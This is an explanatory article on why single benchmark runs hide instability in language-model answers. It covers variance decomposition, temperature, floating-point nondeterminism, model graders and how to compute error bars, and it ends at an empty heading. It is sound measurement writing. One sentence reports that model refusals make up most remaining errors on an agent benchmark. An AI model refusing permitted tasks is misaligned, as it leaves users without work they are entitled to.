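# Why single-sample scores hide the instability of model answers

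## What one run of a benchmark can and cannot show

Run-to-run variation is the change in a language model's measured score when an evaluator puts the same questions to the same model again and alters nothing. It comes chiefly from how the model produces text. Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. Practitioners call this random pick sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, says it is unsurprising that ChatGPT can return different results for the same question, because sampling is involved. A small early difference can change the final answer, since every later token depends on the text before it. If a model opens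 one solution with "factor the equation" and another with "substitute for x", the two solutions may end in different numbers.

A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. In effect, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, those become roughly 0.84 and 0.16 at 0.5, and 0.60 and 0.40 at 2. As T approaches zero, the likelier token's probability approaches one, so temperature zero means always choosing the most probable token. That should give the same answer every time, but Thinking Machines reports that commercial services still vary at that setting. Some users also can't lower the temperature. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, requests to that 2026 Anthropic model must set the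 temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that users can't control the temperature of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. In the simplest case, a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is the average of these marks, so a model with 70 right answers out of 100 scores 70%. A run is one pass of a model over every question, with one answer per question. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which joins nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises several trials per question (which it calls a "test item") to measure the variation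 that sampling causes, and asks evaluators to document the temperature.

### The success rate behind each mark

The mark on each question depends on the probability, p, that the model answers it correctly when asked once. This per-question success rate cannot be observed directly. It equals the combined probability of every possible reply that the grader would mark right.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an Anthropic paper that applies standard experimental statistics to model evaluation, treats the score on a question as a fixed mean plus a random part that averages zero. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the mean is p, the probability that the model answers correctly. The random part is 1 − p when the answer is right, with probability p, and −p when it is wrong, with probability 1 − p. Its variance, or average squared size, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which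 simplifies to p(1 − p). This is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time.

If a multiple-choice prompt gets the model to reply with a single letter, the evaluator can find p without repeating the question, because p is the probability of the correct letter. Miller recommends using that probability instead of the sampled answer wherever the provider makes it available. When the model reasons in writing before it answers, p is no longer the probability of a single token, so the evaluator has to estimate it by asking the question repeatedly.

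### Two variances with a fixed sum

Two imaginary models take a benchmark of 100 questions. Model A has a probability p = 0.7 of answering each question correctly. Model B has p = 1 on 70 of the questions and p = 0 on the other 30. Both have an expected score of 70%, but B scores exactly 70 every time, while A scores between 65 and 75 in roughly three runs out of four.

A and B differ in where the variance in their scores comes from. Within-question variance arises when the model answers the same question differently each time, and it equals the average of p(1 − p) over the questions. Between-question variance arises when p differs from one question to another, and it equals the average squared distance of p from the mean score m. A has a within-question variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and no between-question variance. B has no within-question variance, and its between-question variance is 0.7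 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

The totals agree because of an identity that holds for any set of right-or-wrong questions. Let there be N questions with success rates p₁ to p_N and mean m, and write q for the average of the squared success rates, (1/N) Σ pᵢ². Then:

within-question variance = (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = m − q

between-question variance = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − m)² = q − 2m² + m² = q − m²

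sum = (m − q) + (q − m²) = m − m² = m(1 − m)

At a given mean, how steady a model is depends entirely on q, which has cancelled out of the sum. The general result is the law of total variance, which Miller uses to analyse evaluation scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the same three expressions but calls the within-question part "prediction variance" and the between-question part "data variance".

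An evaluator who runs the benchmark once gets a string of 100 zeros and ones. The variance of that string is s(1 − s), where s is the score, so it adds no information beyond the score. It estimates the sum of the two variances, but not how much each contributes. No other statistic computed from the string can separate them either. Suppose the questions are drawn at random from a large pool whose success rates average m. The model then has probability m of getting a random question right, however the success rates are spread across the pool, and a run looks like 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability m. That probability is the same for a pool of A's kind and a pool of B's kind, so the run can't distinguish them. A record of 68 right and 32 wrong could come from a model that wavers on every question, or from one that always gets those same 68 right and the other 32 wrong.

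Outside knowledge can reduce this uncertainty a little. If nearly all 32 wrong answers are to geometry questions, the model's success rate is evidently lower on geometry than on the rest, so some of the variance must lie between questions. The run still doesn't show whether the model would fail the same geometry questions every time.

The sum is enough for some purposes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The first is the expected accuracy on the fixed questions in the benchmark, and the second is the expected accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. After a single run, uncertainty about generalized accuracy depends only on the sum, so A and B should have the same error bar. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy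 depends only on within-question variance. B has none, so its 70% is exact, but A's 70% is an estimate that the next run will probably change.

### What a second run adds

If the evaluator runs each model again and compares the marks question by question, these are the counts to expect:

| Outcome over two runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 49 | 70 |
| Right once, wrong once | 42 | 0 |
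| Wrong both times | 9 | 30 |

A's count of changed marks will typically differ from 42 by about five, so there is no realistic chance of confusing it with B's zero. In general, a question's mark changes between runs with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected share of changed marks is twice the within-question variance. Wang derives the same factor of two for the variance of the difference between two samples from one model. The evaluator can therefore estimate within-question variance by halving the share of changed marks, then subtract that from m(1 − m) to estimate between-question variance. If a model scores about 70% on both runs and 20 of the 100 marks change, within-question variance is about 0.10 and between-question variance about 0.11.

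Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the formula for any number of runs R. For each question, the evaluator takes the observed success rate p̂, multiplies p̂(1 − p̂) by R/(R − 1), and averages the results over the questions. With few runs, an unstable question looks steadier than it is, and the multiplier corrects for this. With R = 2 the formula reduces to the halving rule. With R = 1 every question looks perfectly steady, since p̂ can only be 0 or 1, and the multiplier divides by zero, so a single run can't provide the estimate. Zhou and colleagues conclude that two or three runs are enough to estimate the split. Their data, from 16 models on 99 programming problems, fall between the two imaginary extremes, nearer to B. About 80% of problems had the same result on all five runs, compared with 17% under A and 100% under B.

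NIST describes a real pair of tests that resembles the A and B example. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. "Penguins in a Table" asks word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models' results differed in two ways that the averages could not show. The models were steadier on each individual table question than on each fallacy question, and their success varied more from one table question to the next.

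The split also depends partly on the temperature the evaluator chooses. Miller gives the example of a true/false benchmark on which success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at a temperature of 1. Within-question variance is then 1/6 and between-question variance is 1/12. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every success rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. Within-question variance falls to zero and between-question variance rises to 1/4. The total is 1/4 at both temperatures because the mean stays at one half, but in other cases the mean changes too. If the success rates run from 1/3 to 1, it rises from 2/3 to 3/4, and model A, on single-token true/false questions, would go from 70% to 100%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, which seems right because the evaluator ends up measuring a different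 configuration of the model and may have increased the variance between questions. Wang found a similar shift in real data when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Within-question variance dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and between-question variance at 0.2, with a similar total.

### Failures that a user can find

One benchmark run can help a user avoid B's failures, but not A's. B's user can list the 30 failures, look for what they have in common, and send similar questions to a person or another program. A's user can also list 30 failures, but on the next run A will answer about 21 of them correctly and fail about 21 of the 70 questions it previously got right. Avoiding the listed questions therefore won't make A's answers to the remaining questions more reliable.

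Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this point about agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and databases. It argues that failure on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks permits targeted mitigation, that failure on a different subset each run does not, and that accuracy cannot distinguish the two. Mitigation therefore requires failures to be identifiable as well as fixed. Repeated runs can show that B fails the same 30 questions each time, but someone has to read those questions to find out whether they share a visible feature. If they don't, the user cannot predict which new questions B will fail. A has one practical advantage when the user can easily check an answer, because asking again will often correct a failure, whereas with B it never will.

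Rabanser and colleagues, whose research underlies the Princeton comment, measure steadiness with outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, with p estimated from repeated runs. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the measure is one minus four times the within-question variance. A scores 0.16 and B scores a perfect 1. A model that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the measure means little without the model's accuracy.

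### Rewording is a separate source of variation

Models can answer an identical prompt differently from run to run, and they also change their answers when a user rewords the request. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish consistency, which means behaving the same way under identical conditions, from prompt robustness, which means behaving the same way across equivalent wordings such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise assigns separate variance components to questions, wordings and repeated runs.

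A study of rewording that tests each wording only once has the same problem as a single run of a benchmark. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge in *Brittlebench* (2026) that, with one run per question and wording, they cannot estimate run-to-run variation separately, so it is included in the variation they measure within each question. The effect could be large for a model like A. Suppose an evaluator gives A five wordings of every question, once each, and the wording makes no difference. The five marks would still not all match on about 83 of the 100 questions, and A would look very sensitive to phrasing. The evaluator has to give the model each wording at least twice to separate the effect of wording from chance.

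## Why identical prompts give different answers, and how far scores move

In principle, an evaluator can stop the random choice of tokens from changing a model's answers. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator, makes the generator produce the same picks every time. Users of commercial models often have neither option. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, doesn't accept temperature zero, and *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) notes that most providers offer no seed or can't keep results the same when their infrastructure changes.

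Answers still differ when a provider allows temperature zero. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* reviews research in which ChatGPT wrote inconsistent code at that setting for a sizeable share of programming problems when researchers repeated the request. GPT-4 varied about as much as the older GPT-3.5. Temperature zero removes random sampling, so something must be changing the probabilities themselves.

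### Why a busy server calculates differently

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A large language model performs billions of additions for each token, and graphics processors divide them among many small processing units, or cores.

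Thinking Machines disputes the popular explanation that answers vary because the cores finish, and the machine therefore adds up their results, in an unpredictable order. Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. They also say that the calculations behind a token normally include no sum that the finishing order could affect.

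They attribute the differences to batch size instead. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together as a batch, and the batch size depends on traffic. The software divides the work in whatever way is fastest for that size. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself, but with a small one, some cores would otherwise have nothing to do, so the software splits each row among several cores and combines their subtotals. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The server would produce the same output if it received the same set of requests, but each user controls only their own.

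Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. After the engineers rewrote the three operations in which batch size affects the order of addition, so that the order was always the same, all 1,000 answers were identical.

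The rewritten software is slower. On a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with one graphics processor and 1,000 requests for answers of about 100 tokens, the standard software took 26 seconds. The first rewritten version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can choose to accept the delay, but customers of a commercial service can't install the fix. The fix also doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. Because the software now resolves every near-tie the same way, asking again no longer reveals that the model was close to answering differently.

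### How a rounding error changes an answer

Before producing each token, a model calculates a score for every candidate token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. At temperature zero, the software picks the token with the highest score. A rounding error can change which token it picks when the top scores are nearly equal, but not when one is well ahead.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows such a reversal. A model was given the same question on two differently configured systems, and its answers matched up to a certain token. For the next token, one system gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the answer continued with "know". The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it continued with "have".

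A single rounding step may explain these figures. The first two probabilities have a ratio of 1.133, which is e to the power 0.125, so the two scores differed by 0.125. The model ran in BF16, a number format that can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If the scores lay in that range, "know" was one step ahead of "have" on one system and level with it on the other.

Once two answers differ by one token, each continues from different text, so they reach different near-ties between possible next tokens and diverge further. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers shared their first 102 tokens, up to the place of the physicist's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later splits turned these two versions into 80 distinct answers.

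Long answers are more likely to diverge because they contain more points where the top two candidate tokens are nearly tied. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, two 100-token answers would diverge about 1% of the time, and two 10,000-token answers about 63% of the time. Yuan and colleagues also found that these near-ties are common in reasoning models, which write the longest answers.

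Answers with different text can get the same score. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, and two solutions to a mathematics problem can reach the same number by different methods. The score changes only if the difference in text leads to a different result.

### Precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested how much these errors affect benchmark scores. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 system configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. They ran the test in each of three number formats. BF16, which is commonly used, stores 7 binary digits after the leading 1, while FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23.

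The table gives the standard deviation of the scores across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. Standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their average. The test was AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
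| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The largest figure, 9.2 points, is about as much as chance can produce on 30 questions. A run's score is an average over its questions, so if the answers are independent, its variance is the average within-question variance divided by the number of questions. Within-question variance can't exceed 0.25, so the standard deviation of the score is at most the square root of 0.25/30, or 9.1 points. Changing the hardware therefore moved this model's score about as much as if it had a 50% chance of getting each question right.

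Much of that comes from the size of the test. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the BF16 figures for all four models lay between 0.8 and 1.6 points. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than 90% of the problems produced answers whose text diverged somewhere, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. Most of the BF16 differences evidently didn't change whether an answer was marked correct, or cancelled out across problems.

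FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the rounding differences to the order in which parallel threads of calculation run. Thinking Machines quotes their account as an example of the explanation it rejects. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because changing the batch size or the number and type of processors can change the order of addition under either one. In both cases, evaluators should record the hardware, batch size and number format along with the temperature.

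### The environment an agent works in

A small difference in an agent's wording can lead to a different action, and the result of that action becomes part of the text the agent continues from. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, on the same task of changing a component called Paginator in the web framework Django. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

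The example shows how far two runs can diverge, but not that the 94th token decided the outcome. Both runs would later have reached many more points where the leading tokens were almost equally likely, and either run could still have ended differently.

The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. In 2026 Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, under six settings for computing resources. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026), a blog summary of the study, reports that the model, tasks and surrounding software stayed the same. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the resources the benchmark lists, with no allowance for a brief spike. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1%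 of the time. Under the strictest setting, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors, and that share fell as the limit rose to three times the listed amount.

A memory limit is a fixed condition, so in one sense the study compares six different tests. ZenML, which summarises the study in a database of case studies, also notes that agents with different resources and time limits aren't taking the same test. But a strict limit probably adds run-to-run variation as well, since a brief spike in memory use may end a task on one run and not on the next. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers have adopted Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed the length limit.

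Test environments also change over time, because tasks often depend on software that other people update. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re list this drift among the defects in agent benchmarks, along with unclear instructions and faulty checks. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed these defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, while the ranking hardly changed. A difference between this year's score and last year's may therefore come from repairs to the benchmark.

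### When the grader is a model

Many benchmarks use a second language model to grade the answers, and its verdicts vary for the same reasons. A question's success rate therefore depends on how often the first model writes a good answer and how often the second accepts it. An evaluator can measure how much of the variation comes from the grader by having it grade the same saved answers again.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, graded the same answers in three identical runs on one day, using Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts. For each prompt, a pinned version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero compared an answer from GPT-4.1 mini with one from o3-mini twice, with the order reversed the second time. The average of the two verdicts decided whether GPT-4.1 mini had won, tied or lost. GPT-4.1 mini's total scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale of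 0 to 100, but between pairs of runs the outcome changed on an average of 21.2% of the prompts.

The total barely moves because the changes go in both directions. Between the first and second runs, the outcome changed on 105 of about 500 prompts, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, for a net change of 7. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the two sides will typically differ by about ten, the square root of 105. A benchmark four times as large would have about four times as many changed outcomes but only twice the net difference, so the average would look even steadier although the same share of outcomes changed.

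Most of the unstable verdicts were close. Yorke used a separate run to measure how strongly the grader preferred one answer over the other. When that run produced an exact tie, 43% of the outcomes changed between identical runs, compared with about 5% when the preference was strong.

How much this matters depends on how people use the verdicts. A one-point change in the total wouldn't mislead someone who only wants to know whether the two models are roughly equal, but it can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Under Arena-Hard's scoring rules, the three runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. Anyone who uses the individual verdicts, for example to train another model or to flag answers for a safety review, would be relying on labels that change a fifth of the time when the grader runs again.

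A more consistent grader isn't necessarily a better one. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to return only a verdict, without reasoning first, and dropped some other instructions, just 5.6% of outcomes changed on a repeat. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, and GPT-4.1 mini's total fell by about 4 points. Switching graders can also change many outcomes while barely changing the total. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a total within 0.2 points of GPT-4.1's but a different outcome on 38% of prompts, about twice the share that changed when GPT-4.1 repeated its own grading.

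### How far single-run scores move

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much sampling changes scores on small mathematics tests. They ran nine reasoning models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using 20 seeds. Their text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The standard deviation can't be 15 points on AIME'24, where 30 independent answers allow at most 9.1, so that figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. Consistent with that reading, their main results show that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, its standard deviation was only 0.3 points, although that estimate comes from three seeds.

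Variation of that size can hide progress or be mistaken for it. The developers of the Open-RS models trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B further and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. In repeated runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues, one of those models, Open-RS1, averaged 28.9% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for the original model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion one. Some of that is sampling noise. Single runs of these models have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and averaging over ten seeds reduces it to about 2. Five such averages, one per cluster, would typically span 4 to 5 points even on identical hardware. The 8-point gap suggests a real hardware effect, but the 6-point gap could easily be chance.

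The same arithmetic applies to a second experiment by Yuan and colleagues, this time with sampling turned on. They averaged 16 runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on each of six system configurations, and in BF16 those averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. They attribute this largely to limited precision, but sampling alone could explain it. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points for single runs of the same model, and averaging 16 runs divides that by four, to 1.6. When a model chooses tokens at random, rounding errors seem to replace one random answer with another without adding much to the spread.

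Scores on larger benchmarks vary less, but still enough to matter. Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests to check each repair. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass back the results, and ran each pair ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8. A developer who runs an old and a new version once each could therefore see a 2-point improvement even if the new version is no better.

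Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores steadier in that study. For the model DeepSWE-preview on one scaffold, the average score fell from 31.4% at a temperature of 1 to 20.4% at zero, but the standard deviation was 1.0 point at both. Potatmitis and colleagues tested three reasoning strategies on three benchmarks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, and found that scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more. They conclude that token sampling doesn't fully explain the variation.

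That conclusion is right, but sampling still matters at higher temperatures. Any one source of variation is enough to make two answers diverge. Whatever the source, the spread in scores then depends on how often the model's alternative answers earn different marks. Without sampling, rounding errors still make answers diverge, but slightly later. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview typically first differed at token 5 with a temperature of 1 and at token 56 with a temperature of zero.

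Even several runs can give a misleading impression of stability. In *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early coding agent, GPT-4 solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of 300 software problems in each of six runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The paper describes this variance as relatively low but notes that results on individual problems change considerably. Its other figures suggest that the totals were close together partly by luck. The agent solved 17.9% of problems in an average run and 23.9% in at least one of two runs, so it solved about 6% only on the second run and about as many only on the first. Halving the 12% of results that changed gives an average variance of 0.06 per problem. The expected standard deviation of a run's score is therefore the square root of 0.06/300, or 1.4 points, nearly three times the 0.5 points observed.

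Averages over a whole benchmark also hide how unstable scores on the hardest questions can be. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) put each of 41 data science questions to OpenAI models 100 times. They scored every answer for completion, accuracy and working code, then calculated the standard deviation on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A question reaches that maximum only if half of the answers get full marks and the other half get nothing. For GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, easy questions on preparing data had a standard deviation of 0, meaning that the result never changed. Medium-difficulty questions on drawing charts reached 0.99 and hard questions on fitting predictive models reached 1.00, so a single run on those questions was about as likely to get full marks as nothing.

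### How often rankings change

A spread of a few points matters most when two models score close together. Potatmitis and colleagues compared 10 reasoning strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano, and 12 models with a single prompting method. They used six tasks and ran each configuration 30 times. They then compared individual runs of strategies or models ranked next to each other on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The best strategy beat the second best in 77% of these comparisons, and the best model beat the second best in 88%. Someone who ran the top two strategies once each would fail to find the better one nearly a quarter of the time.

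In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They ran everything three times at a temperature of 0.7. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs.

This sounds worse than it is, because eight models form 28 pairs and one reversed pair is enough for a ranking to count as unstable, even if the two models are almost equal. The same study tested whether the differences between the leading model, Grok-4, and the others were statistically significant, and using three runs instead of one changed none of the conclusions. Most of the differences were too large for run-to-run variation to hide. A single run can therefore separate a strong model from a weak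 one, but it is unreliable for ranking models with similar scores, which are common near the top of a leaderboard.

### Evidence on newer models

Most of these measurements come from small or older models. Yuan and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, as did Hochlehnert and colleagues. Ni and colleagues ran their tests between March and June 2025 and don't claim their results apply to newer systems. Bjarnason and colleagues used open-weight models, the largest with 123 billion parameters. The grader in Yorke's study dates from April 2025. None of these studies repeated runs of the leading models of late 2026.

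There is some evidence that stronger models vary less between runs. In Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues' tests, Grok-4 changed its answer between runs on about 10% of problems, compared with about 35% for models in the GPT-4 family. In *ReasonBENCH*, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score and the lowest run-to-run noise of the 12 models, while DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B had the two lowest scores and the most noise.

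Within-question variance can't exceed m(1 − m), where m is the average score, so the maximum is 0.0475 for a model that scores 95% and 0.25 for one that scores 50%. A strong model will therefore look steady on a test that it nearly always passes. Evaluators then tend to move to harder tests, where the same model's scores can vary more.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks in business software, gives an example from May 2026. On a task about reimbursing expenses, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The best run of a Claude Opus model also scored 0.80, so a table of best results would have shown it level with Qwen. Such swings still occurred in agents released a year after most of the models in the larger studies, but a single task chosen to illustrate variation can't show how common they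 are.

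## Choosing the number of questions and runs, and computing the error bar

An error bar shows how far a score is likely to be from the quantity it estimates, so an evaluator first has to choose that quantity. It can be benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions, or generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. NIST estimated both for leading models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The error bars for generalized accuracy were wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions were chosen for the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

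Wang argues that benchmark accuracy is the right target only when the questions themselves matter, as in a driving test with a published question list or an attempt on a famous unsolved problem. That seems slightly too strict, because a developer who reruns the same 100 questions after every software update to check for changes also needs benchmark accuracy. But anyone who presents a score as a measure of skill at mathematics or programming is making a claim about questions outside the benchmark, and so needs the wider error bar.

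### The variance of an average score

Suppose an evaluator asks n questions K times each and averages all the marks. Write b for the between-question variance and w for the within-question variance. The average mark on one question can differ from generalized accuracy for two reasons. The question may be easier or harder than most, which contributes a variance of b, and the model may have been lucky or unlucky in its K answers, which contributes w/K. Averaging over n independently chosen questions divides the total by n:

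variance of the score, for generalized accuracy = (b + w/K) / n

Benchmark accuracy concerns only the chosen questions, so their difficulty is no longer a matter of chance and b drops out:

variance of the score, for benchmark accuracy = w / (nK)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Miller derives the first formula, as does *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025). Zhou and colleagues give both formulas.

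Models A and B from the first section both average 70%, but A has a 70% chance on every question while B always gets the same 70 questions right. A has w = 0.21 and b = 0, and B has the reverse. With 100 questions and five runs, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy | 2.05 | 4.58 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 2.05 | 0 |
| All 500 answers pooled | 2.05 | 2.05 |

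The last row shows the common mistake of treating the 500 answers as independent coin tosses and calculating √(0.7 × 0.3/500). This works for A because all its questions are equally hard. B's five answers to a question always get the same mark, so the last four add no information. For B, this formula gives an error bar less than half the correct width for new questions. For the existing questions, B's error bar should be zero.

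In Zhou and colleagues' programming data, the typical pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems. For GPT-4.1, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, when it should have been 18.2 for new problems and 4.1 for the same problems. In simulations modelled on three of the systems, pooled 95% intervals contained the true generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time.

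To calculate the standard error of generalized accuracy correctly, the evaluator averages the K marks for each question, takes the standard deviation of the n averages, and divides by √n. Anthropic notes that Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, does this when the user sets its "epochs" parameter, which controls the number of repeats.

For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator estimates w from the marks on each question, as the first section described, and divides by nK. The standard deviation of the K run totals is a poor estimate when K is small. Wang simulated experiments with five runs of 100 questions and a success rate of one half. The variance estimated from the five totals fluctuated far more between experiments than the estimate from the individual questions, with a variance about 500 times as large.

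### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

In Miller's example, a benchmark's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so b = 1/12 and w = 1/6. The variance with K answers per question is then (1 + 2/K)/3 times the variance with one. Two answers reduce it by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths, but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. On 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points with one answer per question and cannot fall below 2.9 with more.

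Setting the temperature to zero removes w without any repeats, but in this true/false example it also raises b from 1/12 to 1/4, as the first section explained. The standard error therefore stays at 5.0 points, and extra runs can no longer reduce it.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score, and an evaluator can't know the size or direction of the change without measuring it. Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to every question in four benchmarks at a temperature of 0.7, then compared the averages with scores from always choosing the most probable token. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.0% on the reasoning benchmark MuSR with sampling and scored 24.8% without it. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it averaged 71.1% with sampling and scored 74.5% without. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the school mathematics test GSM8K, both scores were 90.2%.

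*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested whether more consistent answers make a comparison more precise. It compared two policies for an agent that searches web pages before answering. One plans all its searches in advance, and the other uses earlier results to plan later searches. The score measures how closely an answer's words match a reference answer. When the model answered repeatedly from the same documents, reducing the temperature from 0.7 to zero cut disagreement between its answers from 14.3% to 3.4%. But the standard error of the difference between the policies' scores hardly changed, going from 2.36 to 2.38 points.

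### How much extra runs can buy

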